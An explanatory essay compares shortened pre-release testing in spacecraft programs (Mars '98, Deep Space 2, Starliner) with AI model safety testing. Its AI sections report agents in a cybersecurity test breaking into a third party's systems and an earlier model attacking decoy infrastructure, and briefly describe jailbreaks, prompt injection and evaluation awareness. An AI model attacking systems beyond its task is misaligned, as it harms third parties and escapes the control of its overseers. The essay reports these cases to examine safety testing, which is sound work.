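# Shortened safety testing before AI releases, compared with spacecraft programs

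## How spacecraft and AI models are tested before release

Pre-release testing checks a complex system before a step that is hard to reverse. That step is launch for a spacecraft and release to users for an artificial intelligence (AI) model, such as a language model behind a chatbot or coding agent. Much of this testing happens late in the schedule because the system must first be complete enough to test. If earlier work overruns and the deadline stays fixed, shortening the remaining tests is the easiest way to recover the lost time.

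Spaceflight has a long record of what happens to testing when a deadline does not move, and of what has stopped organisations from cutting it. NASA, the US space agency, lost Mars missions in 1999 after incomplete testing, and Boeing's Starliner crew capsule later flew with gaps in its testing. More recently, AI developers have reportedly shortened their safety tests. Comparing these cases requires knowing what each field tests, in what order, and who makes the final decision.

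### From requirements to launch

A spacecraft project begins with requirements, which are written statements of what the system must do. Verification is checking that the system meets them. NASA's systems engineering handbook lists four methods: inspection, demonstration, analysis and test. Inspection means looking at the product, for example to check that a safety pin carries a red flag with the words "Remove Before Flight". Demonstration means showing that the product can be used as required, for example by having a pilot sit in a mock-up cockpit and try to reach every control. Analysis uses mathematical models to predict how a design will behave, often before the hardware exists. A test runs the product under controlled conditions and records detailed data, and it takes more resources than any other method. Managers can trade one method for another. NASA gives the example of choosing between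 testing a model and relying on "a less costly but less revealing analysis".

Engineers usually test a spacecraft's parts first. Qualification tests push a design to the extremes of the conditions it may meet, and the range it survives gives its qualification limits. Engineers might qualify a battery from −10 to 40 °C if it will operate between 0 and 30 °C in flight. The extra ten degrees at each end are called margin. NASA qualifies a design once, then runs a smaller set of acceptance tests on every unit to catch faults in workmanship.

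Spacecraft projects also keep margin in their schedules and budgets. In its project management rules, NASA (2024) requires its mission directorates to budget most projects above $250 million for a 70 percent chance of finishing within both cost and schedule, unless the responsible official approves another figure. A project budgeted at that level still has about a 30 percent chance of running late or over budget.

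Next, engineers join the parts and test them together, because parts that work separately can fail when combined. A radio may work on the bench but interfere with an instrument mounted beside it. The last and largest of these tests is the end-to-end test, which takes the entire system through the whole mission in one continuous run. For a science satellite, controllers on the ground send a command, the spacecraft receives it and takes a measurement, and the data travel back through the ground computers to the people who will use them. In its guidance on the final phase before launch, NASA includes the spacecraft, the ground system and the data processing in this test.

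Spacecraft testing follows a principle engineers call "test as you fly", which means testing a system in the configuration and conditions in which it will be used. NASA's handbook therefore recommends a final end-to-end test on the actual flight hardware, set up as for flight, "if possible". That qualification leaves a project under pressure some room to decide that the test is not possible.

When a result differs from what the engineers expected, NASA's guidance is to stop, write a report, and work out whether the product or the test was at fault. If a repair changes the product, it may have to go through verification again. Nobody can therefore say in advance exactly how long a test campaign will last, and a schedule with no slack can be met only if the tests find nothing serious.

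The evidence then goes to a readiness review, a formal meeting where a project presents its results and officials approve or refuse the next step. NASA holds several, including one before major tests, one before it accepts the system and one before flight. NASA's current systems engineering rules (NASA, 2023) require a project to come to the flight readiness review with its verification results, its final certification and a list of every single point of failure (a part whose breakdown alone could end the mission). The project must also have resolved the failures from earlier tests. Some items may still be open if the reviewers judge the remaining risk acceptable.

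The Nancy Grace Roman Space Telescope went through this process in the summer of 2026. Managers from NASA, the telescope mission and SpaceX, which supplied the rocket, held the flight readiness review on 21 August (NASA, 2026). A launch readiness review followed a week later, after which NASA declared the telescope "go" (NASA, 2026). Checks continued in space, and by 22 October the team had finished a comprehensive checkout and moved on to commissioning the telescope for science (NASA, 2026).

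NASA's rules allow a project to accept more technical risk to keep a date, but only if someone has looked at the risk and accepted it. NASA tells its engineers that "engineering rigor cannot be sacrificed for schedules and budgets", but adds in the same sentence that technical risk will be "consciously and deliberately traded against budget and schedule".

### From training to release

AI developers don't have a full list of requirements to test against, as spacecraft engineers do. They train a model by adjusting billions of internal numbers until it predicts its training data well. They then usually train it further with reinforcement learning, a method that rewards better answers. Engineers don't specify the resulting abilities one by one, so testers have to find out what the model can do as well as confirm that it behaves as intended.

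GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released in September 2026, is a well-documented example. During training, a developer saves versions of the model, called checkpoints. The developer can run a safety evaluation on any checkpoint to test for dangerous abilities, harmful behaviour or weak safeguards. Strictly speaking, the result applies only to that checkpoint, because further training can change the model.

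Some of these evaluations came well before release. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes a new "blocking" evaluation of the model's alignment, meaning its tendency to act as its developers intend, which had to come before internal use. A period of restricted use followed before staff could use Astra more broadly as a coding agent. OpenAI had recent reason for caution because, in what it calls the Hugging Face incident, AI agents taking one of its cybersecurity tests had broken into a third party's systems. Astra was not involved, but the incident showed that a capable model can do damage while its developer is still testing it, so the risk begins with internal use or even with the test itself.

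OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) describes a new evaluation based on that incident. The company took the hardest tasks from the same cybersecurity test and placed decoy targets around them, to see whether a model would attack the surrounding infrastructure instead of solving its task. The earlier model GPT-5.6 Sol, without its production safeguards, went after the decoys in 56 percent of the tests, while Astra never did.

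AI capability tests become less useful over time, either because the answers leak into training data or because new models score near the maximum. Someone then has to write replacements while the release date approaches. A vibration table, by contrast, tests the tenth spacecraft as well as the first. Astra scored 100 percent on ExploitBench, a set of tasks in which a model turns known security flaws into working attacks. OpenAI worried about contamination, the possibility that the model had seen the answers in its training data, so it built a second set from 20 serious flaws that had become public more recently, all in V8, the software that runs JavaScript in the Chrome browser.

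In red-teaming, people or other AI models try to make a model misbehave. They may use a jailbreak, which is a prompt that gets around the model's training to refuse harmful requests. On OpenAI's set of cybersecurity jailbreaks, Astra refused 91.5 percent of requests and GPT-5.6 Sol refused 59 percent.

A third-party evaluator, an outside body that tests a model for its developer or alongside it, may also take part in testing. For Astra, OpenAI worked with one such firm, Gray Swan, on prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material the model will read. For example, a web page might contain a line telling an AI assistant to forward its user's email.

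Many of these evaluations correspond to component tests. OpenAI ran its main tests of harmful answers on the model without the finished product's filters and monitors, because it wanted the model itself to behave well. This is a sensible way to examine one layer, but people use the model with those safeguards in place. A simulation on more than 54,000 internal tasks from Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, came closer to "test as you fly". In it, Astra drew roughly half as many flags for serious misbehaviour as its predecessor. Even realistic tests of a model have a weakness that hardware tests lack, because the model may recognise that it is being tested. OpenAI lists this "evaluation awareness" among the limits of its results.

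The developer reports its tests in a system card. The card for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 runs to more than 200 pages, according to the review *Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1*. A card may also cover more than one product. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5.1 describes a single model that the company released in two forms. Fable 5.1 is for general use and has extra safeguards against dangerous work in biology and cybersecurity, while Mythos 5.1 has a different level of safeguards. Testing only the underlying model would not show how well those safeguards work.

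Developers can release a model in stages. Astra went first to a limited set of organisations, with paying subscribers due to follow within days. Developers can also revise a model's system card after release. Nineteen days after publishing the Astra card, OpenAI corrected the model's scores on HealthBench, a health evaluation, because it had misconfigured the earlier run. A week after that, it added an appendix on "dots", always-on agents that run on Astra, a use the card had not described at launch. Anthropic corrected its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 two days after publication, though most of the corrections were small.

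A developer that runs a model on its own servers can keep changing the model and its safeguards after release, whereas spacecraft engineers can seldom change anything but software after launch. Unfinished testing is therefore less dangerous for an AI company than for a Mars mission, though a later fix does not undo what users or the model did before it.

### Who approves the result

NASA is usually the customer. A contractor often builds the spacecraft and does much of the verification, with NASA staff taking part, and NASA then decides whether to accept the spacecraft. Senior safety, engineering and medical officials formally agree or disagree with the decision to proceed before the head of the responsible mission directorate approves launch readiness. NASA also has a technical authority, made up of engineers who are responsible for the technical standards, can refuse a departure from them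 and do not report to the project's manager. The agency still has a stake in the decision, since it wants the mission to fly and has often set the launch date itself. But approval requires several people to agree, and some of them are not responsible for meeting the schedule.

AI developers approve their own products. The large developers have each published a frontier safety framework, a policy that sets which safeguards are required before release for given test results. Under OpenAI's version, the Preparedness Framework, a model can reach the "Critical" level in cybersecurity by finding and exploiting unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without human help. OpenAI wrote that threshold, ran the evaluations, concluded that its model Astra had met it and designed the extra safeguards. On 1 September 2026, it said it believed those safeguards "sufficiently minimize the risk of severe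 harm". It published the system card on 3 September, the day of release, so most outside readers saw the full evidence only after the company had made its decision. Participants in a NASA readiness review, by contrast, must have the technical documents beforehand.

AI companies that approve their own releases sometimes delay them. Axios reported in *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026) that OpenAI slowed Astra's release to add safety testing. OpenAI also paused some of its training for two weeks after the Hugging Face incident. Anthropic decided against general release of an earlier model, Claude Mythos Preview, because of its large increase in capabilities, and gave it only to a limited set of partners for defensive cybersecurity. In each case, though, the company that decided to wait also stood to gain from going ahead.

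Spacecraft and AI models are also held to different standards of success. A spacecraft must either meet a written requirement or get a waiver, which is recorded. Much of the Astra card compares the new model with the previous one and finds it as good or better. This comparison is useful, but it doesn't establish how good the model needs to be, and readers have no list of required tests to check for missing ones.

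### "Faster, better, cheaper"

NASA, too, was once unsure which checks a project could do without. On 28 May 1992 Daniel Goldin, about two months into his job as NASA Administrator, asked the staff of the Jet Propulsion Laboratory (JPL), the California centre responsible for many of the agency's planetary missions: "How can we do everything better, faster, cheaper, without compromising safety?" His policy became known as "faster, better, cheaper". NASA would fly smaller spacecraft more often, so that no single loss would be a disaster for the whole programme. Goldin also moved work to private industry and reduced government oversight, which shifted the agency's role from technical support toward contract administration, according to Government Executive's *NASA urged to get serious about 'faster, better, cheaper'* (2001). Fewer NASA engineers could then see what a contractor had tested.

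The policy produced some notable successes, including the Mars Pathfinder landing of 1997. But when a panel led by Thomas Young reviewed it for NASA's *Mars Program Independent Assessment Team Report* (2000), the panel found no established definition and had to write one. That definition left little room for skipping tests, because "faster" meant removing inefficient or redundant work, and projects should keep proven practices, including testing as you fly and independent review.

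Tony Spear, who had managed Pathfinder, reached much the same view in a study that Goldin had asked him to make. He wrote in *NASA FBC Task Final Report* that "everyone had his or her pet definition" of the approach at his workshops. He insisted that it did not mean taking shortcuts around important tests under pressure. Goldin's remark that "It's OK to fail" had also caused confusion. According to Spear, Goldin meant to encourage managers to attempt difficult missions with a high potential reward, not to excuse failures caused by engineering mistakes.

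Spear and the Young panel both wanted NASA to keep the policy, which makes their criticism of how NASA carried it out more persuasive. But they wrote these definitions in 2000, eight years after the speech, and until then project managers had largely worked out their own. Nextgov's *Fine-tune 'faster, better, cheaper'* (2001) reported that a year later NASA's Inspector General was still asking for written guidance, and warned that without it the agency could not explain the approach to its own managers and contractors. Managers had firm instructions to save time and money but had no agreed account of which tests they had to keep.

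## How fixed dates and budgets cut testing on NASA's Mars missions

Managers had to decide this for themselves on six deep-space missions at JPL. Mars Global Surveyor, Mars Pathfinder and Deep Space 1 launched between 1996 and 1998, and all three succeeded. The other three failed. Mars Climate Orbiter entered the Martian atmosphere on 23 September 1999 instead of going into orbit. Ten weeks later, Mars Polar Lander and the two small Deep Space 2 probes it carried reached Mars, and NASA never heard from any of them again. NASA then set up the Young panel to compare the three successes with the three failures.

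### When only risk can change

NASA's *Mars Program Independent Assessment Team Summary Report* (2000) explains that most of a deep-space project's limits are settled at the start. The positions of the planets determine the launch date, because an opportunity to fly to Mars lasts about a month and comes roughly every 26 months. The choice of rocket limits the weight, and the choice of scientific instruments determines what the spacecraft must be able to do. On the missions the panel studied, the cost was fixed too, so only margin and risk could still change.

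Suppose a supplier delivers a part two months late. A project with spare time uses some of it and tests the part as planned. A project with no spare time can't move the launch, hire more people or drop an instrument, so it has to cut two months from the remaining work, much of which is testing. The spacecraft still launches on time and within budget, but it is more likely to carry an undetected fault.

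Figures from The Aerospace Corporation (2008), a non-profit research organisation that advises the US government on space projects, fit this model. It compared 10 planetary missions with 56 missions in Earth orbit, which can usually launch late. Schedules grew by an average of 3.9 percent for the planetary missions and 38.3 percent for the Earth-orbiting ones. But 30 percent of the planetary missions failed completely, compared with 9 percent of the Earth-orbiting missions, and another 40 percent succeeded only in part, compared with 7 percent. The launch window can't explain the whole difference, because planetary missions are also harder, and with only ten of them, each accounts for ten percentage points.

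The cost limit may have been more flexible than JPL believed. NASA Headquarters thought it had given JPL objectives and constraints that JPL accepted. JPL's managers took them as orders and assumed that the cost could not increase. They also wanted to keep a good relationship with Headquarters, their customer, so they promoted the programme when they should have stated its risks bluntly, and Headquarters took this for agreement. Lockheed Martin, the main contractor, didn't formally report the risks or its departures from accepted practice either. As a result, nobody who could add money or remove an instrument had to decide whether to do so.

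JPL was also short of experienced managers. It had usually run one to four flight projects in a given year, but under "faster, better, cheaper" the number rose to 10 to 15 within about three years, while some of its most successful project managers retired. All three failed missions had managers whom the panel called competent but inexperienced.

### Two spacecraft for the price of one

JPL managed Mars Climate Orbiter and Mars Polar Lander as a single project called Mars '98. In its fuller report, NASA's panel compared the project's development cost with Pathfinder's in 1999 dollars, excluding launch and operations. Pathfinder cost $196 million, including $25 million for its small rover. Mars '98 cost $188 million for an orbiter, a lander and about three times as much science.

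Mars '98 ran short of money for its spacecraft and for management and engineering. It spent $133 million on two spacecraft, almost exactly what Pathfinder had spent on one. Project management and mission engineering together cost $11 million, about half of Pathfinder's $21 million. Mars '98 spent more than Pathfinder on instruments and other science, $37 million against $14 million.

The panel concluded that Mars '98 was underfunded by at least 30 percent, even after allowing for the savings from developing two spacecraft together. If the panel meant 30 percent of what the project needed, the full cost would have been at least $269 million, $81 million more than the project had. If it meant 30 percent of the actual budget, the gap was at least $56 million. The panel blamed part of the shortfall on an aggressive bid from Lockheed Martin.

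The lander also had little weight to spare, according to the *Report on the Loss of the Mars Polar Lander* (2000) by JPL's own review board for the lander and the probes. The lander's rocket could send 565 kilograms to Mars, while Pathfinder's could send 950. At the preliminary design review, an early check on whether a design can meet its requirements, the lander had a mass margin of 15 percent. The board thought at least 25 percent would have been prudent at that stage. Engineers then spent time making the lander lighter when they could have been reducing its risks.

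About ten JPL technical and management staff oversaw the project. At Lockheed Martin, much of the development staff worked 60 hours a week for long periods, and a few people worked 80. Many key technical areas had only one engineer, so nobody else was working closely enough on the same problem to notice a mistake.

To save money, the project adopted a rule that analysis and computer modelling could replace system tests. The board thought this was generally sensible, but found that the project had relied on some models that nobody had properly checked. These included modelling of how firing the descent engines in short pulses would affect the lander's stability.

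The board also listed 45 functions that a prudent project would have verified for the flight and landing, and judged the work on 14 of them inadequate. It found fault with 8 of the 13 functions that engineers had verified by analysis, but only 5 of the 27 tests it assessed. Part of this difference is expected, because engineers often use analysis where realistic tests are hardest. Most of the weaknesses were in the last phases of the descent, which are very difficult to reproduce on Earth. Still, the board wrote that a project would normally expect to launch with every item on the list adequately verified.

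### The tests that were missing

#### Mars Climate Orbiter

Navigators at JPL needed to know how much the orbiter's small thrusters pushed it each time they fired. Lockheed Martin supplied these data in pound-based units, although the specification called for metric ones. A pound of force is about 4.45 newtons, so the navigators underestimated every push by that factor. Each error had a small effect, but the errors added up over the nine-month journey.

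The panel found that the ground software that produced these data was inadequately tested. Checking one of the software's results by hand against the specification could have exposed an error that large. The panel also found that the navigation team, which might have caught the error in flight, was too small, had too little training and didn't understand the spacecraft. The team noticed oddities in the orbiter's path but didn't trace them to the error, and it hadn't prepared to use the last opportunity to correct the course.

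A units check is cheap, so the tight budget contributed to this failure only indirectly, through staffing and organisation. To save money, JPL had handed the spacecraft to a separate operations project at launch, so the manager who had overseen its development was no longer responsible for it. The operations staff were looking after four spacecraft at once.

#### Mars Polar Lander

Mars Polar Lander had a sensor in each of its three legs to detect the ground. When any leg touched down, the software was supposed to shut off the descent engines at once so that the lander wouldn't tip over. But the legs unfolded while the lander was still high up on its parachute, and the jolt could make a sensor send a false signal for a few thousandths of a second.

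The software read each sensor 100 times a second and recorded a touchdown if two readings in a row were positive. A false signal lasting 20 milliseconds or more would always produce two such readings. The software kept this record but did not use it until the lander was 40 metres above the surface. At that height, it checked whether any sensor was stuck in the "on" position. The false signal had passed by then, so the sensor appeared healthy, and the software shut off the engines based on the old record. The lander would have fallen and hit the ground at about 50 miles per hour. Engineers later fixed the fault for the next lander by adding one line of code that cleared the record.

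Lockheed Martin ran a full test of the landing system before launch, but the touchdown sensors were wrongly wired because of a design error. According to Spaceflight Now, Thomas Young told reporters that the sensors therefore produced no signals when the legs unfolded. Engineers corrected the wiring but did not repeat the test. In January 2000, they tested the legs on a similar lander planned for 2001, and the sensors gave a false signal in four out of five tests.

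The written requirements had a gap too. Engineers knew that the sensors gave false signals, and a requirement for the whole lander barred the software from using the sensor data until the lander was just above the surface. The software team's own requirements left this rule out, so nobody wrote a test for it. NASA's *Probable Scenario for Mars Polar Lander Mission Loss (1998)* (2001), an entry in the agency's collection of lessons from past projects, notes that no test plan at any level included a check for such signals. It advises engineers to repeat a test after correcting a fault in it unless they have a clear reason not to.

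After the orbiter's loss in September, more than 50 senior JPL experts reviewed how the landing could fail, and they listed a premature signal from the touchdown sensors as one possibility. Lockheed Martin described how it had designed and tested the software, and the experts had no remaining concerns. Their final report is dated 1 December, two days before the landing. A leg test like the one in January, run a few months earlier, might have revealed the flaw in time for controllers to send the lander new software.

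The lander sent no data during its descent, so the engine shutdown is only the probable cause. JPL's board couldn't rule out other causes, including loss of control and unsuitable ground. Young held that if the lander reached the last phase of its descent, the software almost certainly destroyed it.

#### Deep Space 2

On Deep Space 2, managers knowingly removed a test to save time. Each probe was to hit the ground at about 200 metres per second without a parachute. One half would bury itself up to a metre deep while the other stayed on the surface to transmit. The buried half had to survive a shock of about 30,000 times Earth's gravity, and the surface half about twice that.

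The original plan included an impact test of a complete probe with its power on. The project dropped this test midway through, partly because of the schedule and partly because it had a better use for the test probe than destroying it. Reviewers discussed the decision openly at a risk review in June 1998, and senior managers at JPL and NASA Headquarters agreed to it. This process was much better than the lander's, since the right people knew about the risk and accepted it, but it left the main thing the probes were supposed to demonstrate untested.

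The engineers ran more than 50 impact tests for the probes, according to JPL's *Mars Polar Lander/Deep Space 2 Loss*, which contains the board's detailed findings on them. These tests used separate pieces or stand-in hardware with the power off, and the engineers inspected each piece afterwards. They never impact-tested a complete, flight-like radio system. The flight batteries arrived too late for impact testing, so the project relied on results from an earlier batch, in which one of eight cells had been damaged. No one tested the antenna in air as thin as that on Mars, where the electric field at its tips could break down the surrounding gas and weaken the signal.

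Some of these gaps had technical causes. The project had no air gun suitable for firing a probe together with its protective shell. The design also made it impossible to check the probes once they were inside their shells, so nobody knew what condition they were in at launch or on the way to Mars. JPL's board found four plausible causes of the loss and couldn't choose between them, so it's impossible to say whether the deleted test would have saved the mission. But tests could have investigated two of the four causes, a failure of the electronics or batteries on impact and a breakdown at the antenna.

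### Why the other missions worked

Mars Global Surveyor and Pathfinder also had to meet a Mars launch window, so a fixed date alone doesn't explain the failures. Both missions had experienced managers, stable requirements and adequate margins, and NASA's panel found that both had rigorously followed proven engineering practices. Mars Global Surveyor was also a single orbiter that reused instruments and several other systems from Mars Observer, an earlier mission. The panel put its development cost, including the value of what it had inherited, at about $250 million, well above that of the whole Mars '98 project.

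Deep Space 1 is the most useful comparison for AI releases. It tested 12 new technologies, including an ion engine. Much like the missions that failed, it began with an inexperienced manager, too little margin and many problems. But it had no planetary launch window to meet. JPL's senior managers stepped in, reduced what the spacecraft had to do and delayed the launch by several months. The panel judged that without this flexibility the risk would have been excessive. An AI developer that sets its own release date can also delay by a few weeks, whereas a Mars mission that misses its launch window must wait 26 months for the next one.

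The panel judged the margins knowing how each mission had ended, which may have made the successful projects look better run than they were. Deep Space 1 succeeded although the panel rated its engineering practice as mixed. It's also hard to separate the effects of money and experienced managers, because Mars Global Surveyor and Pathfinder had both and Mars '98 had neither.

### Complexity, time and money

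David Bearden, an engineer at the Aerospace Corporation, tried to answer the question with a larger sample. In May 2000 he presented a study of more than 40 small US spacecraft from the 1990s, about half of them built for customers other than NASA. He ranked the spacecraft from lowest to highest on 21 characteristics, such as mass, power and data rate, and converted each rank to a number between 0 and 1. He averaged each spacecraft's numbers to get a complexity index. He then plotted the index against cost and development time and marked the missions that had failed or suffered serious problems.

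*Exploring the Limits of "Faster, Better, Cheaper" With Mission Cost Risk Assessment* (Smart, Fryer and Born, 2001) gives the resulting curves. For a spacecraft of complexity *x*, the typical cost in millions of 1997 dollars was 2.23*e*^(3.92*x*), and the typical development time in months was 20.4*e*^(1.24*x*). The first curve accounted for about 80 percent of the variation in cost, and the second for about 46 percent of the variation in development time. Bearden concluded that more complex missions were more likely to fail, and that managers could use the curves to spot missions with too little time or money for their complexity.

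Smart and colleagues did their study for NASA's Goddard Space Flight Center, whose experience with small, cheap missions had been better than Bearden's conclusions suggested. They tried to reproduce his results with Goddard's data, and cut his list of 21 characteristics to 14 because several measured nearly the same thing. The link between complexity and cost weakened, with complexity explaining 66 percent of the variation, and the link with development time almost disappeared, at 7 percent. Only half of the failed missions had cost less or taken less time than was typical for their complexity. The team also found that the complexity index largely tracked spacecraft weight, and that the sample included several satellites designed to work for only a few hours or days.

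The data behind their charts include five of JPL's missions. The figures in brackets come from putting each mission's complexity into Bearden's curves.

| Mission | Outcome | Complexity | Spacecraft cost, 1997 $ million (typical) | Development, months (typical) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mars Global Surveyor | Succeeded | 1.00 | 111 (113) | 18 (71) |
| Mars Pathfinder | Succeeded | 0.73 | 135 (39) | 36 (51) |
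| Deep Space 1 | Succeeded | 0.90 | 83 (76) | 33 (62) |
| Mars Climate Orbiter | Failed | 0.89 | 78 (73) | 30 (62) |
| Mars Polar Lander | Failed | 0.77 | 78 (46) | 30 (53) |

All five took much less time than the curve predicts. Mars Global Surveyor was the furthest below it, but that mission succeeded, and it reused equipment, which the index doesn't take into account. Deep Space 1 and Mars Climate Orbiter are almost identical on every measure, yet only Deep Space 1 worked. Both Mars '98 spacecraft cost somewhat more than the curve predicts, which seems to contradict the Young panel. But the curve describes typical spending on small spacecraft in the 1990s, which may not have been enough for a Mars landing.

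A later case also suggests that a short schedule is less dangerous when a project has enough money. Before NASA launched its two Mars Exploration Rovers (MER) in 2003, The Space Review reported that they fell among failed missions with complexities of roughly 0.6 to 0.75 on the schedule chart, but among missions that had mostly succeeded on the cost chart. Bearden told reporters, "MER is very fast, but we think NASA funded it adequately." Both rovers landed safely and worked for years. Bearden's curves can show that a project is unusually hurried or cheap, but not which tests it has left out.

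### Was the policy at fault?

The Young panel defended "faster, better, cheaper" because it saw no other way for NASA to afford its planned missions. It thought NASA should accept the risks of new technology and ambitious science, but never the added risk from poor design reviews or incomplete testing. To support this, the panel stated that new technology had caused none of the failures. That claim is hard to defend for Deep Space 2, which was built to test new technology and failed for unknown reasons.

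JPL's board also warned against rejecting all the cost-saving methods used on the lander and probes. One problem with these verdicts is that anyone can defend a failed policy by saying that people applied it badly. The panel's version is easier to test, because a reviewer can measure a project's margins before launch and check whether it has dropped any planned tests.

The Los Angeles Times' *Panel Faults NASA's Mars Missions* reported that Representative Dana Rohrabacher, who doubted that a lack of money was the real problem, called more funding "the easy way out". Repeating the leg test would probably have cost very little compared with a shortfall of $56 million or more, which supports his view. But the project had too few people with time to notice that the test needed repeating.

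Others argued that NASA should judge the missions as a whole and accept a few failures in order to fly more often. The political scientist Howard McCurdy, in a 2001 book on the policy, counted 16 such missions in the 1990s and found that together they had cost less than one conventional planetary mission.

This argument works when cutting tests reduces a mission's cost by a larger fraction than it reduces the chance of success. If each mission costs *c* and succeeds with probability *p*, NASA gets *p/c* successes per dollar. Cutting tests that make up a tenth of the cost is therefore worthwhile if the chance of success falls by less than a tenth, for example from 90 percent to anything above 81 percent. Repeating the leg test would easily have been worth its cost, because the flaw it could have revealed was almost certain to destroy the lander.

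The calculation also assumes that one failure doesn't make another more likely. The two Mars '98 spacecraft had the same budget, the same main contractor and many of the same staff, so the same mistakes could put both at risk. The orbiter was also supposed to relay the lander's data to Earth, although the lander had other ways to send them.

Flying many cheap missions makes more sense if engineers learn from each loss. When Mars Polar Lander was lost, they had little to learn from because the project had saved money by not having the lander send data during its descent. The project paid only for things that directly helped the lander reach the surface safely, and senior managers had agreed to this. JPL's board considered the choice reasonable for that project but unjustifiable for a programme that planned to land on Mars again.

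NASA still flies missions on this reasoning. It grades them from A to D by how much risk it will tolerate, with D allowing the most. ESCAPADE, a pair of small orbiters that it sent towards Mars in 2025, is in class D. Whether such missions are good value is still disputed. In a 2026 analysis reported by Universe Today, Ari Koeppel and Casey Dreier of the Planetary Society, which promotes space exploration, looked at 90 science missions launched between 1994 and 2023 and concluded that relying mainly on missions costing less than $100 million would not produce high-impact science.

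An essay in TerraDaily took a position between the two, favouring large numbers of small spacecraft, but only for jobs simple enough to suit them. It warned that when a complex mission occasionally succeeds on too little money, managers learn to keep gambling. Years later, Bearden described a similar problem at NASA in *Space Exploration on a Budget Balances Risk and Innovation*. He complained that the agency was putting unreasonable pressure on all its missions equally, when it should have chosen the most important ones and funded them properly.

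## What Starliner flew without having tested

Boeing designed its Starliner capsule to carry astronauts to the International Space Station, which orbits so close to Earth that a launch can usually slip by days or weeks. Starliner therefore had no planetary launch window to meet, and NASA and Boeing postponed its flights many times. Yet all three flights so far have exposed faults that ground tests had missed, or that engineers had seen and not resolved. Years of delay did not close the gaps in Starliner's testing, although a delay of several months had helped to save Deep Space 1.

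### Buying seats on a company's spacecraft

After NASA retired the Space Shuttle in 2011, it depended on Russian spacecraft to take its astronauts to the International Space Station. Its Commercial Crew Program paid private companies to develop and own replacements, which NASA would then pay to use. In 2014 NASA awarded fixed-price contracts of $4.2 billion to Boeing and $2.6 billion to SpaceX. It wanted two different spacecraft so that it could keep flying crews if a fault grounded one of them.

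Under a fixed-price contract, the company pays for any overrun, so an additional ground test costs it money and earns it nothing, although a failed flight costs it much more. Boeing's overruns had passed $2 billion by 2025, according to SpacePolicyOnline's *NASA Classifies Starliner CFT as Type-A Mishap, Leadership Changes Coming* (2026).

The contract also changed what NASA could see. NASA distinguishes insight, which means following a contractor's work, from oversight, which means having a say in it. Jared Isaacman, who became NASA Administrator in December 2025, said the agency had applied the two inconsistently. He thought NASA's "limited-touch" approach had left it without the knowledge it needed to certify a spacecraft to carry people.

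NASA's internal auditor, the Office of Inspector General (OIG), reached a similar conclusion in June 2026. Its report, *NASA’s Commercial Crew Program Faces Schedule Delays, Cost Increases, and Safety Challenges*, found that the agency was initially overconfident in Boeing because of the company's long experience and its use of components that had already flown. NASA accepted unrealistic launch and test schedules, and the resulting shortfalls affected the hardware, the software, the propulsion system and the testing of the flight simulator. The contract gave NASA only a limited right to obtain Boeing's simulator training data, and NASA chose not to use it, so it never fully analysed the failures that occurred in the simulator.

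Despite the fixed price, NASA also paid Boeing to reduce delays. In 2019, NASA's Office of Inspector General questioned $187 million in such payments, though its 2026 summary puts the amount questioned that year at $43 million.

### December 2019: a clock set too early

Starliner first flew on 20 December 2019, without a crew, on an Atlas V rocket. Boeing planned an eight-day flight that would dock with the International Space Station and return. The capsule landed after two days without reaching the station.

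Before liftoff, Starliner copied the time from the rocket's clock, but the rocket sets that clock correctly only during the terminal count, the last part of the countdown. NASA explained in early 2020 that a coding error made Starliner copy the time before the terminal count began. This left Starliner's clock wrong by about 11 hours.

The error had no effect while the rocket was carrying Starliner. After separation, the capsule had to fire its engines at a set time to reach a stable orbit, but its software relied on the wrong clock and missed the burn. The capsule fired its small thrusters far too often, used up much of its propellant and entered the wrong orbit. Ten thrusters failed, and radio interference disrupted commands from ground controllers.

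Boeing and NASA then searched the software for other errors while the capsule was still in orbit. They found one in the code for separating the crew capsule from the service module just before re-entry. The service module sits behind the capsule and carries most of the thrusters and propellant. The faulty code could have made it fire the wrong thrusters and hit the capsule instead of backing away. Engineers corrected the code in time, and the two parts separated safely.

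Boeing had divided the mission into segments and tested the software for each one separately. John Mulholland, Boeing's programme manager, told reporters in February 2020 that a single run from launch to docking would have taken more than 25 hours. The launch segment ended when the capsule separated from the rocket, shortly before the engine burn. Mulholland acknowledged that if the test had continued through the burn, engineers would have seen the capsule miss it.

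Testing the next segment separately could not reveal the error either, because testers set the clock themselves at the start of such a test and can't see whether it would have been correct after a launch. Mars Polar Lander's false record of touchdown had likewise carried over from one phase of the flight to the next.

Boeing missed the separation error for a different reason. It had tested that code with an emulator, a program that stands in for a piece of hardware, and the emulator did not match the real thruster controller closely enough to expose the mistake. An end-to-end test with the same emulator would probably have missed it too. To catch both errors, Boeing needed a longer and more realistic test.

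By early March 2020, a joint NASA and Boeing team reviewing the flight had identified 61 corrective and preventive actions for the two software errors. Boeing accepted all 61 and agreed to improve its code reviews, run better end-to-end tests and use emulators that were closer to the flight hardware. The team's full list, completed that July, contained 80 recommendations. After separately reviewing its own role, NASA decided to place staff alongside Boeing's software team, recheck that the software controlled the hazards it was supposed to, and audit Boeing's test scripts.

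The joint team's investigation was limited to the two software errors and the radio problem, which NASA called the three primary anomalies. The ten failed thrusters were not on that list. The clock error seemed to explain their failure, since it had made the capsule overuse its thrusters, but thrusters failed again on both of the next flights, when the clock was right.

### The second uncrewed flight

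Boeing repeated the test at its own expense. During a check before launch in August 2021, 13 of the 24 valves that control the flow of oxidizer in the service module stayed shut. Oxidizer is the chemical that lets fuel burn without air. Engineers concluded that some of it had seeped through the valves' seals and reacted with moisture to form an acid, which corroded the valves. Boeing replaced the service module, and the flight slipped to May 2022.

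This time Starliner reached the station, docked and landed as planned. Three thrusters at the rear of the service module shut down during the flight, but the capsule had enough spare thrusters to continue.

Isaacman later criticised how NASA and Boeing had handled the faults on both uncrewed flights. In a letter to NASA's staff, quoted by NASASpaceflight (2026), he wrote that investigators had often stopped at the direct cause, applied a fix to it or "accepted the issue as an unexplained anomaly". He said they had sometimes got even the direct cause wrong because they had not followed the data far enough.

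Isaacman was relying on an independent Program Investigation Team, which matters because a new administrator has an obvious reason to be hard on his predecessors. NASA set up the team in February 2025, and it finished its report that November, before he took office. NASA released the report, about 311 pages long, on 19 February 2026.

According to The Space Review's *We failed them* (2026), the investigators found that engineers had evidence of a thruster problem before the 2019 flight. Tests had shown that thruster temperatures "could exceed qualification limits". A part may still work outside those limits, but nobody has shown that it will.

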